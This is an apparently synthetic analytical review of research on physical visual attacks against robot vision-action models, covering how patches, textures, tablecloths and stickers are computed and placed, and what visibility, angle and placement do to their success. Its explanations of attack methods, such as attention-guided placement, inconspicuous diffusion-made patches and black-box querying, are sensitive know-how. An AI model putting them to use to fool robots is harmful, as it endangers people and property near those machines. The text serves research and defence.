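# How visibility, placement, viewing angle and lighting limit physical visual attacks on robots

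## What a physical visual attack on a robot is and what it must survive

In a physical visual attack, someone places an object, a print or a light in a robot's surroundings to make its vision system err. The attacker has no access to the robot's software while it runs. The robot's camera captures the planted item along with the rest of the scene, and the robot misreads the scene and acts on the mistake. Researchers have built such attacks against robot arms, household robots, road vehicles and drones, and have done much of the testing in simulators.

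### From edited pixels to printed patches

Research on visual attacks grew out of image recognition. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) dates its start to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that alterations too faint for people to notice could change a neural network's answer. In one example, they added a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog, and the classifier AlexNet labelled it an ostrich. Formally, the attacker looks for a change ρ to an image I such that M(I + ρ) ≠ ℓ while ‖ρ‖ < η, where M is the model, ℓ is the correct label, and η is a cap that keeps the change small.

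A neural network is a very long formula, so anyone with a copy can find such a change by computing how the output would shift if each pixel grew slightly brighter or darker. OpenVLA, a widely studied open robot model, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values. Nudging every value slightly in the harmful direction has a large total effect, whereas random nudges of the same size mostly cancel out.

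Adding ρ to an image means changing the picture after the camera has taken it, which Akhtar and colleagues call a digital attack. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out that this requires hacking into the camera system. A physical attacker only needs access to the scene, which is why *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) considers physical attacks more concerning.

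A physical attacker does not directly control the pixels that the camera records. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) attacks image classifiers with a projector and models the captured image as I = π_c(π_p(x), s, v). The attacker chooses only the pattern x, and the rest depends on the projector π_p, the scene s, the camera π_c and the viewpoint v. A patch is printed instead of projected, and printers do not reproduce patterns exactly. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared digital patches with camera images of their printed copies and found large differences in pixel values. Faint changes rarely survive printing or projection and then capture by the camera, so physical attackers tend to use conspicuous patterns in a small area instead of trying to make the changes invisible.

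Many "patch" results for robots fall between digital and physical. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) shrinks the camera image to the model's input size and then pastes the patch over 5% of it, an area of about 50 by 50 pixels. The pasted patch is never blocked, tinted by lighting or tilted. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a 25 cm square patch lies on a simulated table and the simulator draws it in perspective, with objects hiding parts of it. Only a test with a printed patch and a real camera includes every physical condition that an attack must survive.

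In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) report that the robot failed in up to 100% of runs when the patch was pasted into simulator images, and in 43% when a printed patch was placed in front of a real arm. The tasks also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the camera alone. The results headed "Physical" in their tables are easy to misread, because they come from simulator runs with patches that the team computed on real-world footage. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) use the heading the same way in *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

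### Carriers and robots

A physical visual attack usually uses a flat adversarial patch, a printed pattern that its maker computes to fool a model. A patch is cheap, but it works only from the side it faces. An adversarial texture covers a whole object, such as a T-shirt tiled with a pattern that is visible from every direction. *DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a tablecloth, which falls between a patch and a texture, because people are less likely to inspect or remove a natural-looking cloth.

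An attacker can make a written sign without any computation. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed a sticker bearing the name of the requested object in simulated homes. In most of the runs they counted, the robot picked up the sticker, or the thing in front of it, instead of the object. A sign can also carry an instruction. The vision system may then read the words correctly, and *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fault to giving those words the authority of a command.

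Attacks that use light don't touch the target, so *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) calls them "contactless". Attackers have used projectors, laser beams, shadows and reflected light. Most of this work targets narrow tasks such as traffic-sign recognition, according to *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), so it applies only indirectly to robot arms.

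The conditions a physical attack must survive depend on where the robot's cameras are mounted. Many laboratory arms have one fixed camera, overhead or at shoulder height, with a constant view of the table. Others add a wrist camera that moves with the gripper, so an attack patch can fill the image at one moment and be out of view the next. Cameras on vehicles, drones and household robots move with the robot, so their distance and angle to the patch keep changing.

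The software matters as much. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movement. At each step, OpenVLA outputs three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It picks each number from 256 evenly spaced values, and Wang and colleagues (2024) note that shifting a number to a neighbouring value has almost no practical effect. World action models, a newer, related type, also predict how the scene will change.

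A modular robot splits the work among separate parts. In Iranmanesh and Liu's household robot, a detector outlines objects, a second model called CLIP picks out the one that matches the request, a map stores the result, and a planner drives the robot to the stored spot. If text on a sticker causes a wrong label, that label stays in the map after the sticker leaves the camera's view. The original robot was not vulnerable to such stickers because its detector does not respond to text. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to imitate newer designs.

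### The chain of conditions

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the 2024 one) provides a good example. A robot arm under an overhead camera runs OpenVLA and must pick up a bottle and put it into a pot. The attack is a printed square, 18 cm on a side. Six things have to happen for the square to make the robot fail at this task.

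1. Someone puts the square in place, and it stays there. This takes access to the workspace, and a colleague who tidies the bench ends the attack.
2. The square falls within a camera's view. The overhead camera covers only part of the room, and the arm itself can pass between the lens and the print.
3. It covers enough pixels. The model works on a shrunken image, and doubling the distance to the camera leaves a flat print with about a quarter of its pixels.
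4. The pattern keeps its effect at that angle and in that light. Tilt squashes it, lamps tint it, and the printer has already altered its colours. In 2017 researchers disputed whether any pattern could hold up before a moving camera, and expectation over transformation (EOT), which computes a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views, came out of that period.
5. The photographed pattern changes the model's output, and by more than a neighbouring value or two.
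6. The change lasts long enough to alter what the arm does. The arm takes new pictures as it moves, so it may correct one bad action with the next, or the errors may pile up.

Other papers list many of the same difficulties. *AdvScene* (2026) names viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing and sensor noise, and the survey by Liu and colleagues adds occlusion and the robot's dynamics.

The attack works only if all six conditions hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only 53% of the time. Independence is a poor assumption, though. An attacker who finds one good spot in front of a fixed camera may satisfy conditions two to four together all day, whereas no such spot exists for a drone in flight.

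Experiments rarely test the whole chain of conditions. Wang and colleagues mounted their square on a rigid support, roughly facing the camera, so the setup guaranteed access and view, and largely the angle. The arm's success rate then fell from 72% to 12%. This is strong evidence about the last two conditions, and about one print in one room's light, but not about how often an attacker would meet the earlier conditions.

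### What the success rates count

The task success rate is the share of runs in which the robot completes its task. In the bottle trial, the robot succeeded in 36 of 50 runs (72%) without the square and 6 of 50 (12%) with it. An attack's effect is the drop in success rate, here 60 percentage points.

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its stated goal, and papers define that goal differently. For their simulator tests, Wang and colleagues define the rate as one minus the robot's success rate under attack, so every failed run counts as a success for the attack. By that rule, the bottle trial scores 88%. Their second real task, moving a toy tiger between two bowls, scores 92% even though the robot's success rate fell by less (from 58% to 8%), because the arm already failed 42% of the time without an attack. Han and colleagues count the same way, so their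 table lists an attack success rate of 23.5% for a robot that is not under attack.

Xia and colleagues try to exclude those ordinary failures by measuring the share of otherwise successful runs that fail under attack. Their rate is ΣC(1 − A) / ΣC, where C is 1 if the robot completes a given run without the attack and A is 1 if it completes the matching run with it. The bottle figures would give a rate of 83% if the six runs that succeeded under attack matched runs that also succeeded without it.

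This measure is fairer, but it still counts some failures that the attack didn't cause, because a robot that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time by chance. In one group of simulated tasks, Xia and colleagues replaced the plain reference surface with random natural textures, and the robot's success rate rose from 60% to 66.7%. The formula still gave an attack success rate of 33.3%.

A 90% attack success rate can mean that a mediocre robot failed nine runs in ten, or that the attack spoiled nine in ten runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Iranmanesh and Liu count an attack as successful when the robot picks up the wrong object, which happened in 40 of 59 runs (67.8%). They had excluded the other 1,140 of their 1,199 runs because the unattacked robot failed too early for them to attribute a failure to the sticker. In *VIPA*, a success is a wrong label on a photograph, with no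 robot involved.

None of these rates shows whether the computed pattern itself disrupted the robot, because a large bright square on a table adds clutter, which can disrupt a robot on its own. Separating the two effects requires an unoptimised control, such as a random or plain pattern of the same size in the same place. Liu and colleagues ran one in simulation, and the results differ sharply between robots.

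| Simulated robot model | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% |

These are task success rates, averaged over four groups of tasks. The random patch alone accounts for more than half of the drop for FastWAM and about an eighth for LaWAM. In the simulator tests of the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, random noise raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 28.3%, so nearly all the harm there came from the computed pattern.

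The bottle trial has no such control. The 2026 team compared the printed square only with no square, and a random print might have lowered the arm's performance by five points or by thirty. A factory owner loses the same bottles either way, but the cause matters to a defender because a robot that fails when it sees any unfamiliar square needs better training before it needs protection from attackers.

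### Any failure, or a chosen action

An untargeted attack tries to cause any error, while a targeted attack tries to cause a particular one. For an image classifier, the target is a specific wrong label. For a robot, it may be a specific movement, such as holding still or driving forward. Liu and colleagues pursue a goal between the two, in which the attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle but not how.

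Failure rates are a bad measure of how well an attacker steers a robot, because an arm that flails at random and an arm that freezes on the attacker's cue both fail the task. Han and colleagues therefore also report attack precision, which is the share of steps in a run that match the attacker's chosen action, averaged over runs. In their test on a real robot, the arm stopped when the printed patch entered the camera's view, resumed when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they brought it back.

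An attacker can also control part of a robot's movement without making its task fail. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to hold one of an arm's rotations at zero, and the robot still completed about a third of its simulated runs. They attributed this to the task, since grasping a bowl hardly needs that rotation. For someone standing beside the arm, the direction of a wrong movement matters more than whether the task fails, but a failure rate doesn't distinguish an arm that stalls from one that lunges.

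## Whether the robot's cameras see the attack

A planted pattern can affect a robot only through the images that reach its model. The pattern has to be within a camera's field of view, with nothing blocking it, and cover enough pixels. Because a robot takes many images and often has several cameras, the pattern also has to appear in enough frames and camera views to change what the robot does.

A larger pattern is easier for the robot's cameras to see, but it is also easier for people nearby to notice.

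### How many pixels a pattern gets

When a flat pattern squarely faces the camera, its size in the image follows a simple formula:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × object width ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view. A camera with a 640-pixel-wide image and a 69° field of view therefore has a focal length of 320 ÷ tan(34.5°), or about 466 pixels. Wang and colleagues used an 18 cm square in the bottle trial. At 1 m from this camera, a square that size spans 466 × 0.18 ÷ 1, or about 84 pixels.

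Shrinking the picture to a 224-pixel model input leaves the square about 29 pixels wide. At 3 m it is about 10 pixels wide, and any tilt narrows it further.

Many vision models then cut the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turn each square into a list of numbers before relating the squares to each other. A 224-pixel image holds 16 rows of 16 squares. The patch is about two squares wide at 1 m but smaller than one square at 3 m, where the shrinking has also removed most of its fine detail.

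Han and colleagues measured how patch size affects OpenVLA's failure rate in simulation, using patches computed with full access to the model. The failure rate stayed modest while the patch covered 1% of the image or less, then jumped to 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%. If the picture keeps its proportions when it is shrunk for the model, the 18 cm square covers 1.7% of the model's image at 1 m, drops below 1% at about 1.3 m and covers 0.2% at 3 m. At those failure rates, moving the print back by less than half a metre could turn a strong attack into a weak one. The threshold may differ for other models and patterns, and even in this test, results varied most between repeats when the patch covered 2–3% of the image.

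A large object carrying the pattern stays well above such a threshold. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern for a simulated 60 by 40 cm tablecloth. In typical runs, the cloth filled 12–24% of the main camera's view and 23–41% of the wrist camera's. They also adapted two earlier patch methods, EDPA and UPA-RFAS, to the cloth. With the original patches pasted into the images, a robot running the VLA Pi0 still succeeded in 49% of runs under EDPA and 63% under UPA-RFAS. With the cloth versions, those rates fell to 14% and 25%. The success rates of Pi0's successor, Pi0.5, fell less, from 68% to 57% under EDPA and from 84% to 64% under UPA-RFAS.

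Some of that extra harm comes from clutter, since a plain cloth alone lowered Pi0's success from 90% to 76%, though it barely affected Pi0.5. The patch and cloth versions were also trained differently, so size isn't the only difference between them.

Even a pattern that fills the cameras' view can have little effect. The RefCloth pattern lowered the success rate of a third model, X-VLA, by only about 6 points compared with a plain cloth. A pattern computed for X-VLA itself lowered it by 77 points, although the cloth was the same size and the cameras saw about as much of it.

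### Hidden objects and missing frames

A pattern can take effect as soon as it appears. In one simulator test, Wang and colleagues kept their patch out of the images for the first 10 or 30 frames and then inserted it. In the first frame with the patch, the model's movement command usually pointed 30° to 60° away from the arm's normal course.

A robot may recover from one wrong movement if the next images are clean. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested faults rather than attacks, but its results give an idea of how well robots cope with gaps in their vision. Blacking out whole frames for part of a run, or filling them with noise, lowered the success rates of six robot models by 13 to 29 percentage points, while removing one of the two camera views lowered them by 64 to 89 points. This suggests that an attack loses much of its force when it is only intermittently in view, although a computed pattern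 may do more harm per frame than a black image.

With a wrist camera, an attack can influence how long it stays in view, because the camera moves with the gripper. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, simulated a gripper with a wrist camera reaching for a soup can near a textured mustard bottle. The robot failed in 82% of runs when the texture was designed to pull the gripper towards the bottle, and in 15% when it was designed only to disturb the robot's movements.

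The paper's explanation is that the first texture kept the bottle in view, whereas the second pushed the camera away from it, after which the robot recovered. This is plausible, but the second texture also changed the robot's movements only about a tenth as much on average as the first did, so some of the difference in results may come from a weaker pattern.

Partly hiding an attack object weakens the attack only modestly. Lee and colleagues tested this on a real robot by blocking 40–70% of the object from view. In one setting, the robot failed to reach its target in 57% of trials, compared with 73–77% when the object was in full view. In another, it failed in 50%, compared with 60–63%. With 30 trials per condition, these differences amount to three to six trials. If a pattern covers the object all the way round, the camera can still see much of it when half the visible surface is hidden.

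### How many cameras see it

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, directly varied the number of cameras. They wrapped a computed texture around a sphere with a 3 cm radius and placed it in the workspace of a simulated two-armed robot, which had one camera overhead and one at the end of each arm. The robot ran one of two VLAs, Pi0 or RDT, on 13 tasks, such as shaking a bottle and opening a laptop. The team chose these tasks partly because the models were good at them. The sphere's position was random in each run, but at least two cameras could always see it.

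On a clear table, the sphere cut RDT's average success from 60% to 27% and Pi0's from 77% to 37%. When the simulator also varied the lighting and materials and added stray objects, success fell from 33% to 2% for RDT and from 36% to 2% for Pi0. (These averages come from the task-by-task results. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly.)

The table shows how far success fell, in percentage points, depending on which cameras could see the sphere.

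| Cameras that see the sphere | RDT, clear table | RDT, varied scene | Pi0, clear table | Pi0, varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 32.3 | 31.2 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
| Two | 26.1 | 24.7 | 31.2 | 26.9 |
| One | 15.8 | 14.3 | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| Top camera only | 12.4 | 11.8 | 14.9 | 12.7 |
| Wrist cameras only | 17.9 | 16.2 | 21.3 | 17.4 |

When one camera sees the sphere instead of three, the robot's success rate falls about half as much, which is still a substantial drop. The drops in the two columns are similar, but the robot succeeded much less often in the varied scenes even without the sphere. There, a sphere seen by one camera caused about 43% of otherwise successful runs to fail, compared with about a quarter on the clear table.

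The wrist cameras mattered more than the top camera. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the wrist views containing more of the information the task requires. Distance probably contributes too. With the camera from the worked example, a ball 6 cm across is about 10 pixels wide in the model's image at 1 m and about 49 pixels wide at 20 cm. It is unclear whether the last row of the table covers one wrist camera at a time or both together. If it covers both, it compares two wrist cameras with one top camera.

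#### Why a larger sphere did less

Spheres with a radius of 1–2 cm did less harm than the 3 cm one, which fits the pixel formula. A 5 cm sphere also did less harm than the 3 cm one, which is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues say it often extended past the edge of the image as the arms moved, so the cameras saw it only intermittently.

This explanation can't be complete. A larger ball resting on the same spot fills all the space a smaller one would, so part of it is in view whenever the smaller ball would be. However, the camera may see only a cropped, magnified piece of the larger ball's pattern. The team also computed the texture to work when scaled up or down by 20%. If they reused it on the 5 cm sphere, they enlarged it by 67%, far outside that range.

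#### What a plain ball would have done

Yang and colleagues did not test an unoptimised control, such as a plain sphere, but their other experiments give a rough idea of how much the texture mattered. When they computed textures with parts of the method switched off, the weakest one lowered success by only 8 to 12 points, compared with 31 to 40 points for the full method on a ball of the same size. Unless a plain ball is more disruptive than a patterned one, most of the damage came from the particular texture.

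#### The sphere on a real robot

The team then 3D-printed a copy of the sphere and tested it on a real two-armed robot in five of the tasks. RDT's success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6% and Pi0's from 60.2% to 28.4%. Yang and colleagues divide these falls by the falls on the simulated clear table to get a "transfer rate" of 81.4% for RDT and 82.2% for Pi0. One sentence in the paper mistakenly presents the transfer rates as the falls in success.

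A transfer rate of about 82% sounds as though printing, real lighting and camera errors took away nearly a fifth of the attack's strength. But the real robot was worse at the tasks to begin with, so it had fewer successes to lose. As a share of the unattacked success rate, the falls look like this:

| Same five tasks | Simulated clear table | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| RDT | 54% | 59% |
| Pi0 | 51% | 53% |

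By this measure, the sphere worked at least as well on the real robot as in simulation. Its results there were a few points better, but the differences mean little because the paper doesn't give the number of real runs. The real trial also had no plain sphere for comparison. The team didn't vary which cameras could see the sphere on the real robot, so the camera results rest on simulation alone.

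#### When one camera stays clean

The tablecloth experiments separate the effects of the two cameras more clearly. Liu and colleagues tested Pi0.5 on tasks where the cloth lay on the floor under the objects, and had the simulator show the attack cloth to one camera and a plain cloth to the other. The robot succeeded in 98 of 100 runs when both cameras saw the plain cloth, 88 when only the main camera saw the attack cloth, 75 when only the wrist camera did, and 34 when both did.

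The combined fall of 64 points is nearly twice the sum of the separate falls. In 38 runs, the robot succeeded when either camera alone was attacked but failed when both were. One clean view often seems to be enough for this robot to recover, so a camera that does not see the attacker's surface helps a defender a lot.

No real cloth can change its pattern for only one camera, so this was a test to find the cause, not a realistic attack. It also does not show that wrist images are inherently more important, because the cloth filled about three times as much of the wrist view.

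Better evidence for that comes from tests without any attack. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, blanked the wrist camera on simulated arms, and success fell by about 56 points. Shifting the target object by 10 cm in the wrist view lowered success by 33 points. The blank image itself, rather than the loss of the view, might disrupt a robot trained with two cameras, but *TAVIS* (2026) avoids that problem by retraining simulated humanoid robots without wrist cameras. When the robots could move their head cameras, their average success was 27.5% without wrist cameras and 47.1% with them. However, one policy trained on a single picking task did just as well without the wrist views.

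### What people notice

People see much finer detail than these models do. In a 224-pixel image spanning 69°, each pixel covers about 0.3°, while a person with normal eyesight can see details of about a sixtieth of a degree. A pattern large enough to affect the model is therefore easy to see for anyone near the camera who looks at it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a serious weakness of physical attacks, because people can easily spot and remove unnatural ones.

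In a still-image test reported in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020), 102 people marked which images they thought contained a synthetic patch. They flagged 94% of images with a standard patch and 37% of those with a patch designed to blend in. They also flagged 12% of untouched images, so some of the 37% reflects guessing.

*IAP* (2025) reports the lowest detection rate. In its study, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean and altered images side by side. They picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time with IAP's method and 94.5% of the time with an older one. However, IAP's patches are nearly invisible digital changes, and printing and photographing them would probably erase them.

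The participants in both tests knew they were looking for patches, but a worker passing a bench may see a ball or a tablecloth without suspecting anything. Detection rates from such tests probably overstate how often people would notice an attack, and they don't measure how often people would remove it.

#### The price of blending in

Making a pattern less conspicuous usually weakens the attack. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which deals with traffic signs, calls this trade-off inherent to patches. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, where the attack imitates natural damage to a sign, it succeeded more often as the damage grew and the sign looked less like a clean one. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) tested printed stop signs with a camera moving towards them and found that visible attacks generally fooled the classifiers more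 often than inconspicuous ones.

The conflict also arises while the pattern is being computed. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024), a study of patches against navigating robots, used colour to fool the model and transparency to hide the patch from people. Adjusting both at once could set these two aims against each other, so the study adjusted the colours first.

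Han and colleagues made natural-looking patches that seem to avoid the trade-off. They used a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in small steps. Starting from an ordinary picture, they adjusted each step towards an image that would make the robot carry out a chosen action. With full access to OpenVLA, their patches made the simulated robot fail every run, matching the best noisy-looking patches. The ordinary picture alone raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%.

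When the attacker could see only the robot's chosen actions, the natural-looking patches caused failures in 86% of runs. A noisy-looking patch computed under the same restriction caused failures in 42%, barely more than the ordinary picture. Patches computed on a version of the model trained with real-world footage caused failures in 79%, somewhat below the 86%.

These results don't rule out that making a patch look natural weakens it. With full access to the model, both kinds of patch reached the maximum failure rate of 100%, which would hide any loss of strength. Tests with small patches would reveal a loss, but Han and colleagues measured the effect of size only for their own patches. Their attack also needs many queries when it has no access to the model's internals. The default setting uses about 200,000 queries per patch, and with a sixteenth of that number the failure rate in their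 test dropped from 100% to 49%. They reported no failure rates for their trial on a real arm, so the strength of the printed patches is unknown.

It is also uncertain how natural the patches look to people, because Han and colleagues scored them with six image measures, such as patch smoothness and the colour difference across the patch's edge, and not with human raters. An earlier method, PS-GAN, was meant to produce patches that resemble ordinary graffiti, but the people in the 2020 test flagged 90% of the images that contained a PS-GAN patch.

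## Where the attack is placed in the scene

Placement is a pattern's position relative to the task's objects, the robot and its cameras. It partly determines visibility, but a pattern can have different effects in two positions even if it takes up the same number of pixels for the same length of time in both.

*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested FastWAM, a world action model, on a simulated arm, with a square of random colours pasted into one corner of the main camera's image for the whole of each run. The square lowered the robot's success rate from 97.65% to 81.45% when it was in the upper left corner, but only to 97.55% when it was in the upper right. It was 81 pixels wide in both places, and each figure comes from 2,000 runs, so the difference of 16 points must come almost entirely from position.

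### Why position could matter

The simplest reason placement matters is that an opaque patch hides whatever is behind it. A print pasted over a drawer handle removes the handle from the image, and a blank sheet of paper would do the same.

A print that lies flat under an object changes the background against which the model has to pick out the object's outline, without hiding any of the object. The print is also close to the gripper during the grasp, so a wrist camera sees it at short range when a small error in movement is enough to make the gripper miss the object.

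Models also assign a weight to each part of an image, in a calculation called attention, and parts with larger weights contribute more to the result. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mapped these weights for a VLA and found them highest on the target object and the robot's arm. They conclude that the model first finds the arm, then the object, and then plans a movement from one to the other.

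In one test, an ordinary picture of a robot arm used as a patch raised the failure rate of one version of OpenVLA from 16% to 66%, while random noise raised it only to 27%. If the model mistakes the patch for its arm, it plans from the wrong starting point, so the patch's position should affect which way the movement goes wrong. However, the picture had little effect on two other VLAs. On the same group of tasks, UniVLA's failure rate rose from 2.4% to 4.8% and CronusVLA's from 7.4% to 8.2%.

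Attention can also make position less important, because it spreads information across the image. It replaces the description of each part with a weighted average over all the parts, which in matrix form is A × V, where V holds the descriptions and A the weights. A patch can change both, so the result changes by

AΔV + ΔA·V + ΔA·ΔV

In *TAPDreamer*, Lu and colleagues measured these terms for a computed patch in the part of FastWAM that encodes the camera images. The last term, which combines changed weights with changed descriptions, was the largest. The attention step raised the share of the disturbance (measured as squared change) outside the patch's area from less than 1% to 71%. With a random patch, the share stayed below 1%. A computed patch in a corner can therefore disturb the model's description of the whole scene.

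### One patch in four places

Liu and colleagues, in *One Patch, Many Policies*, ran the largest test of placement on a simulated table. They computed the pattern for their 25 cm square using only FastWAM. For each of ten long tasks, they put the square under the first movable object that the instruction named, and adjusted its colours to maximise

D = ‖H_p − H_c‖ ÷ ‖H_c‖

Here H_c is the set of internal numbers from which FastWAM produces its next 32 actions, and H_p is the same set when the patch is in view. A large D means the patch has changed those numbers a lot. The formula doesn't specify any particular wrong action.

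They then tested the finished patch, unchanged, on FastWAM, two other world action models (LaWAM and Cosmos Policy) and two VLAs (Pi0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA). The table gives task success rates across 400 runs, 100 from each of four groups of tasks. "Centre", "lower left" and "lower right" are positions on the tabletop as the main camera sees it.

| Robot model | No patch | Random patch by the object | Computed patch by the object | Computed patch, centre | Computed patch, lower left | Computed patch, lower right |
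|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 77.75% | 76% | 85.25% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 80.25% | 84.25% | 91.25% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% | 76.75% | 80.25% | 88% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 75.25% | 86.25% | 85.5% |
| Pi0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 50% | 72.75% | 77% |

The computed patch reduced success most when it was next to the object, for all five models. For four of them, the drop at any other position was less than half as large. The exception was Pi0, whose success fell by 43 points with the patch in the centre of the table, compared with 69 next to the object. A second patch, computed with a different measure of distance, gave results within six points of the first patch's at every position.

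The square was the same physical size in all four places, but the wrist camera probably saw much more of it under the object than at the edge of the table. Some of the effect of placement therefore probably comes from visibility.

#### How much of the difference is clutter

A random patch by the object harmed FastWAM more than the computed patch did anywhere else. In the Spatial task group, the computed patch by the object did no more harm than the random one. FastWAM succeeded in 58% of runs with the computed patch and 55% with the random one, with 100 runs per condition.

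Most of the other models behaved differently. For LaWAM and OpenVLA-OFT, the computed patch did more harm in each of the other three positions than the random patch did next to the object. The same was true of Cosmos Policy and Pi0 in two of those positions. In the third, the lower right, the two patches were within two points of each other.

Liu and colleagues tested the random patch only by the object, so how much harm it would have done elsewhere is unknown. By the object, the computed colours lowered LaWAM's score by about 50 points more than random colours did. In the other positions, the computed patch lowered it by at most 19 points in total, and clutter may have caused some of that drop. So the colours themselves lost most of their effect on LaWAM when the patch moved.

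For FastWAM, the computed colours added 27 points to the attack's effect near the object and at most 19.5 elsewhere. Most of the difference between placements could therefore come from clutter, which does more harm near the object.

#### Moving the patch to a second object

Six of the long tasks involve two movable objects. Liu and colleagues moved the patch from under the first object to under the second and changed nothing else. Across the five models, the robots completed only 10 of 300 runs.

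The robot usually failed at the object with the patch. In 253 of the 290 failed runs (87%), it handled the first object correctly, and videos showed that most failures occurred while it was handling the second. The attacker could thus choose which object the robot would mishandle by where they placed the patch. This control was weakest with Pi0, which handled the first object correctly in only 38 of its 60 failed runs.

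This test had no random patch either, but it included patches computed with four other methods. In the same position, these left average success rates between 11% and 47%. A print under the second object evidently lowered success in general, but how much depended a lot on the pattern.

### Position or training

The comparison between the object and the rest of the table has a second weakness. Liu and colleagues varied the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast while computing it so that it would work under different conditions, but they always kept it under an object. It may have done less harm on open table because those positions affect the robot less, or because the team had never adjusted the pattern for them.

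The *TAPDreamer* experiments separate these two explanations, though with patches pasted into images. Lu and colleagues computed a patch for the upper left corner of the main camera's image and tested it in all four corners. They also computed a new patch for each corner. The table shows FastWAM's success rates in these tests. Without a patch, its success rate was 97.65%.

| Corner | Random patch | Patch computed for the upper left | Patch computed for that corner |
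|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 81.45% | 0% | 0% |
| Upper right | 97.55% | 93.5% | 0% |
| Lower left | 96.2% | 94.85% | 0% |
| Lower right | 93.8% | 95% | 0% |

The original patch made the robot fail every run in its own corner but had little more effect than random colours in the others. A patch computed for one of those other corners made the robot fail every run there too. Every corner was vulnerable, and the original patch was weak in the others only because the team had computed it for a different corner.

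If the same is true of physical patches, Liu and colleagues' results may overstate how much an attack depends on being placed near the object. A patch computed for the lower right of the table might do much more harm there than theirs did, but they didn't test one, and there are reasons to doubt that the corner results carry over directly.

The robot's success rate was 0% in the corner test, so the test couldn't show whether the attack works better in some corners than in others. The patches covered 6.54% of the model's input, which combines the main and wrist views. In a separate test of size, the robot succeeded in 65.6% of runs when the patch covered 3.35% of the input, but in only 3.85% when it covered 3.96%. The corner patches were much larger than both, and smaller ones might work in some corners and not in others.

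The original patch may also have failed in the other corners because moving it changed its alignment with the image encoder's cells, which has little to do with the scene. At its coarsest stage, FastWAM's encoder divides the picture into cells 16 pixels wide. The team moved the patch by 143 pixels, one pixel short of nine whole cells. A pattern tuned to exact pixels could lose much of its effect from that shift alone. Moving the patch by 144 pixels would be an easy check.

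An attacker can't rely on such exact alignment with a printed patch, because the camera vibrates, the print lies slightly askew, and a wrist camera's view changes at every step. Lu and colleagues also ran 50 trials per condition on a real SO-101 arm, where the patch cut FastWAM's success from 92% to 0%. Their pictures show the patch in two positions, but the paper's ethics statement describes the attacks as changes to the model's input images, so the team may have pasted the patch into the real camera's pictures instead of printing it.

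Simulator tests by Wang and colleagues, who also ran the bottle trial, suggest that position still matters to some extent even when the attacker computes the pattern for it. Their method first picks a position and then computes the colours. It scores each part of the image by the largest attention weight it receives from any word of the instruction, then picks the block of nine parts with the highest total score. On ten tasks, patches in these positions generally caused more failures than patches in random positions. The team tested only one group of tasks and left comparisons with better rules for choosing a position to later work.

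They also warn that attention is only a proxy for what drives the model's decisions. A region that gets high attention may simply be where the target object is, in which case placing the attack near the object is much the same as placing it where the model attends.

### The claim that location does not matter

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from *TAPDreamer*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It describes its attack, UPA-RFAS, as "insensitive to patch location". The tablecloth study adapted this method.

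They designed the patch to work in different positions. While computing it, they repeatedly pasted it into images at new random positions, tilted and rotated, which is expectation over transformation with position as one of the things that vary. They also added a reward for drawing attention to the patch wherever it was. The reward was roughly the extra attention from the instruction's most influential words to the patch, minus 0.8 times any extra attention from those words to the rest of the image.

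In simulation, the patch cut the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of tasks from 98.25% to 5.75%. The team fixed the patch's position in advance for each group, choosing places where it wouldn't cover any objects, so the drop wasn't caused by hidden objects. But the tests never compared one position with another, so they reveal little about how placement affects the attack.

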